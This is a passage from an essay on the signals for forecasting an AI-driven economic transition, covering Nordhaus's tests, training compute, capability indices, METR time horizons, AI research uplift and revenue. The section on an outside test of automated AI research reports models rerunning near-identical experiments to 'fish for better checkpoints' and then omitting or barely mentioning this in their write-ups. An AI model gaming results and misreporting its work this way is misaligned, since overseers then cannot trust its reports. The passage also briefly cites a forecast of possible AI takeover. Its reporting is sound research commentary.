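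Christiano, by contrast, treats economic output as the signal to watch. He expects a four-year doubling of output as a warning, which would require growth of about 19% a year and be hard to miss. But his view of the timing has changed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in talks and a podcast in November 2026, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. An economy growing at 3% cannot complete a four-year doubling in that time. If the danger is that close, the doubling test can only show afterwards how abrupt the takeoff was, much as Kokotajlo feared.

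### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

One can look for changes that should come before a jump in output. The economist William Nordhaus worked out what these would be in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defines a singularity as a boundary after which improvements in information technology and AI make economic growth rise sharply. Whether the economy can reach it depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour.

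In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson describes a typical simulation in which labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. The simulation has the CES form that Hanson used to join growth modes, with the power a = 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2, so the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises with the 0.2 power of effective capital.

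Suppose capital starts with a third of all income and nobody builds any extra machines:

| Year | Capital's share of income | Growth of output, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 77% | 7.7% |

Growth accelerates even though innovation never does, because the part of the economy that improves quickly makes up a growing share of the total. In practice, people would reinvest some of the extra output, which would speed up growth further.

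The model implies six things that should be visible on the way. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* goes through Nordhaus's results:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital takes a larger share of income | Rising slowly |
| Capital goods become cheap quickly | Slow price falls, except for computers |
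| Capital grows relative to output | It was shrinking slightly |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Rising slowly |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

In four of the six tests in Nordhaus (2021), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the trend was moving away from a singularity. In the other two it was moving towards one, but so slowly that Nordhaus put any singularity after 2100. He published this final version before the boom in spending on AI data centres, so the tests are due for a rerun.

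The six tests would have had a mixed record in the Industrial Revolution. British real wages were still not rising a decade after growth in total output sped up, so the wage test would have wrongly ruled out a transition already under way. The most promising test is probably information technology's share of capital, the only one that tracks a small part of the economy separately.

### Computing power used in training

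Most AI forecasters prefer to measure the technology itself. The simplest measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a standard language model it is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, estimated in 2024 that the figure for the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months.

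Compute has a real unit, unlike most measures of intelligence, and outsiders can partly estimate it from chip purchases. But it is an input, and a better training method can produce a better model from the same number of operations.

It also seems not to reflect the latest change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup.

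*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a likely cause is another kind of compute, the experimental compute that researchers use to try out ideas before a large training run. If so, observers who tracked training runs were right to measure compute but measured the wrong portion of it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An alternative is to measure what models can do. Any single test is useful only for a while, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many tests into one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit

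expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α shows how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Old and new models need never take the same test, as long as some models in between have taken both.

The index has sped up twice. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the index's growth rate roughly doubled in early 2024. METR found the second speedup using Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

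Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The scale is another weakness, because nobody knows whether a point near the top represents the same improvement as a point lower down. If each recent point represents only about half as much improvement as an earlier one, the speed-up disappears. Converting brain volume into capability raises the same problem, and choosing a standard unit doesn't solve it.

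Scores are also a weak guide to performance on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, yet on these tasks Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Fable about 82%. A forecaster who needs to know when AI will change the economy would want to predict performance on tasks like these, and the index does not show this difference between the two models.

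### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's own measure has a more natural unit. It asks how long a task takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, a third of 24-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks. A horizon of 12 hours is therefore a long way from reliably doing a day and a half's work.

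AI time horizons are growing very fast, but the estimated rate depends on the starting date. In its January update, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 197 days over the whole series and 131 days since 2023, equivalent to 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and projected that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 as one source of gains ran out. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the current fit still gives a doubling time of about 129 days.

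Part of that acceleration came from a change in the test tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's previous set of tasks and 131 days with the new set, while the estimate for the whole series hardly changed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the new version as the same method with a larger set of tasks.

The task set is now too easy for the best models. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, which METR corrected from an initial 14.5. An early version of the next major model, Claude Mythos, reached at least 16 hours, about the most the tasks can measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a forecaster, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 470 days of progress at the current rate, so one measurement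 can't place a model on the trend to within a year. The post's more robust observation is that Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks that take people longer than eight hours.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This makes them less useful as a warning sign, because the tests stop working just as the models become capable enough to matter. Brain size, by contrast, did not become harder to measure as it approached the human level.

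Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks used to measure the time horizon as unrealistic. It is also unclear which horizon would matter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had used the time horizon to forecast when AI could replace a company's human programmers, but they call its weaknesses "huge". They don't know which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. At the current pace, a horizon of 16 hours would reach a working month in about 14 months, but nobody has shown that a horizon of that length has any special significance.

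### AI's contribution to AI research

Lifland and colleagues prefer to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if uplift rises from 1.1 to 1.2 to 1.4, the remainder doubles each time, although uplift itself grows by only 9% and then 17%.

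This measure is closer to the supposed cause of an AI transition, which is that AI helps to build better AI. Self-improvement alone is not enough, since Engelbart's self-improving tools led to no transition. A transition depends on how large the effect is and whether it keeps growing.

AI companies have begun to publish figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers inputs such as use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves), the research process, and outputs such as experiments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help:

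| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Suppose that in March agents succeeded at 46% of the tasks in one half of their workload and none in the other half. Researchers could have doubled the overall success rate just by no longer delegating the second half. The increase accurately describes what happens at OpenAI, but a better test would give old and new agents the same tasks.

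Use of agents is growing faster than anything else in the report. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, a rate that doubles use about every six weeks. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds an even faster recent trend. Such growth cannot last long, because at 62% a month the median researcher would be using about $780,000 worth a day by October 2027. Heavy use also does not show that agents work well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop", but credited agents with some key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

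Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. Claude provides some of the ratings used to calculate the 26% figure.

#### From METR's estimate to a forecast

METR's study of Anthropic tried to measure the effect on progress itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The arithmetic is roughly

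1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Using the 1.4 that METR found across all developers would give about 1.3 instead. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.6. The estimate also did not come from an experiment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

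Lifland and colleagues had not expected a number like 1.7 so soon. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave it a chance of under 4% by November 2026. They responded by moving their forecasts sharply forward. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than work without it. Their methods give these dates:

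| What the forecast extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra uplift from each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Uplift that staff report themselves | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

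Several of the rows rely on the same few measurements from the same company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The last row is the most questionable, because its model gave the observation less than a 4% chance. The model may be wrong, and selecting the few runs that matched the observation doesn't correct it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

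Tadepalli adds that evidence about automating AI research does not show how well AI would do in other fields. People who expect slower progress often accept that AI could become superhuman at machine learning, where computers can quickly check many results. They doubt that it could then master fields where data are slow to collect, and METR's study does not address this.

#### Tests of AI research from outside the companies

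METR has also begun to measure uplift by experiment. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment removes the problem of people choosing easier tasks for the better model. But this was a pilot on one task with a clear target, and it compared only the two models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

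A harder test gives less reason to expect fast automation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, neither of which had seen the method. They gave each a strong existing baseline and 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access.

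On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training and excluding the gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. A company that relied on such results would need people to check every one.

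Newer models that probably remembered the published method still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried it and abandoned it after several bad results. So both coming up with an idea and carrying it out are still difficult for AI.

These results are consistent with METR's, because a laboratory can move much faster if agents write its code and watch its experiments, even if people still supply most of the ideas. One invention is also a small sample, and Owen and Bye stress that current models do far better than those of a year ago. But the two kinds of evidence imply different futures. If AI mainly speeds up the routine parts of research, the parts people still do will increasingly limit progress, and a 1.7-fold speed-up could level off. A rise in AI's share of original ideas would be a sign of a coming transition, but so far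 the companies have published little about that share beyond interviews.

### AI revenue as a fast-growing sector

Revenue is harder to dispute than a test score because customers are spending real money. Lifland and colleagues proposed it in August as another basis for forecasts. Forecasters can also apply the fast-sector method to it directly, though that method worked fairly well for coal and badly for wind.

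Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, counts $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. World product is roughly $120 trillion, so the two companies' share was about 0.083%. The table assumes that the rest of the economy doubles every 20 years:

| AI revenue doubles every | Adds to world growth now | Equals the rest of the economy in |
|---|---|---|
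| 7.6 months | 0.17 percentage points a year | 2033 |
| Year | 0.08 | 2037 |
| 2 years | 0.03 | 2049 |
| 5 years | 0.01 | 2094 |

The first row corresponds to tripling every year. OpenAI's revenue grew almost that fast in the year to the third quarter of 2026, reaching $10 billion for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Even at that speed, the effect on world growth is far smaller than its usual year-to-year variation. If tripling continued, AI would add a full percentage point to world growth by about early 2028, so anyone watching only total growth would have little time to react.

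Revenue somewhat overstates the sector's size because it includes payments to suppliers, which world product excludes. But the revenue figure leaves out other AI companies and any benefit that customers don't pay for. Even if the true share were ten times smaller, the first row would move back by only about two years. Whether the growth continues matters more than the exact share.

OpenAI's revenue growth may have paused. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI describes it as "rapidly growing". If revenue were tripling each year, it would have risen by about 20% in those two months, to $60 billion.

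In September, many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Either definition would work for the fast-sector method, but an observer who switched from the higher figure to the lower one could easily mistake the change in definition for a fall of almost 30% in revenue.

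Two flat months at one company are weak evidence that the sector is slowing, especially because customers can move to a competitor. Coal's growth in England slowed for half a century after 1700 and then recovered. But coal merchants did not depend on investors to cover their costs. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, and it spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. Some of its growth may come from low prices, which could end if investors stopped covering its losses. As with coal and wind in 1800, the revenue trend alone doesn't show whether growth will last.

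### Which metrics forecasters extrapolated badly

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd also scored 18 months of forecasts of metrics like these and found that nearly everyone had guessed too low. Superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

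Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had passed that by July. The forecast was five months late, a fairly modest error in timing, although revenue that triples each year grows by nearly 60% in five months.

Forecasts of test scores were much less accurate. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. The S-shaped formula behind the ECI helps explain the error. A model scores almost nothing while its capability is well below a test's difficulty, and then a moderate gain in capability takes it through most of the range. Extending a line through the early scores therefore usually gives a forecast that is far too low. A better forecast needs an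 estimate of where the steep part begins, which is hard to get from early scores.

People who predicted AI capability from earlier capability were too cautious, but the smooth version of Roodman's model, which predicted economic output from past output, was much too bold. It required growth after 2019 to be several times the actual rate. Nordhaus's expectation of no early singularity has held up so far. Neither record supports predicting economic output from AI capability, which is the forecast that matters for an economic transition.

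Todd's scores also come from a single period in which AI progress sped up, when almost any steady extrapolation would have been too low. A cautious forecaster would have seemed just as wrong in Britain in 1707, but growth in output per person slowed again soon afterwards.
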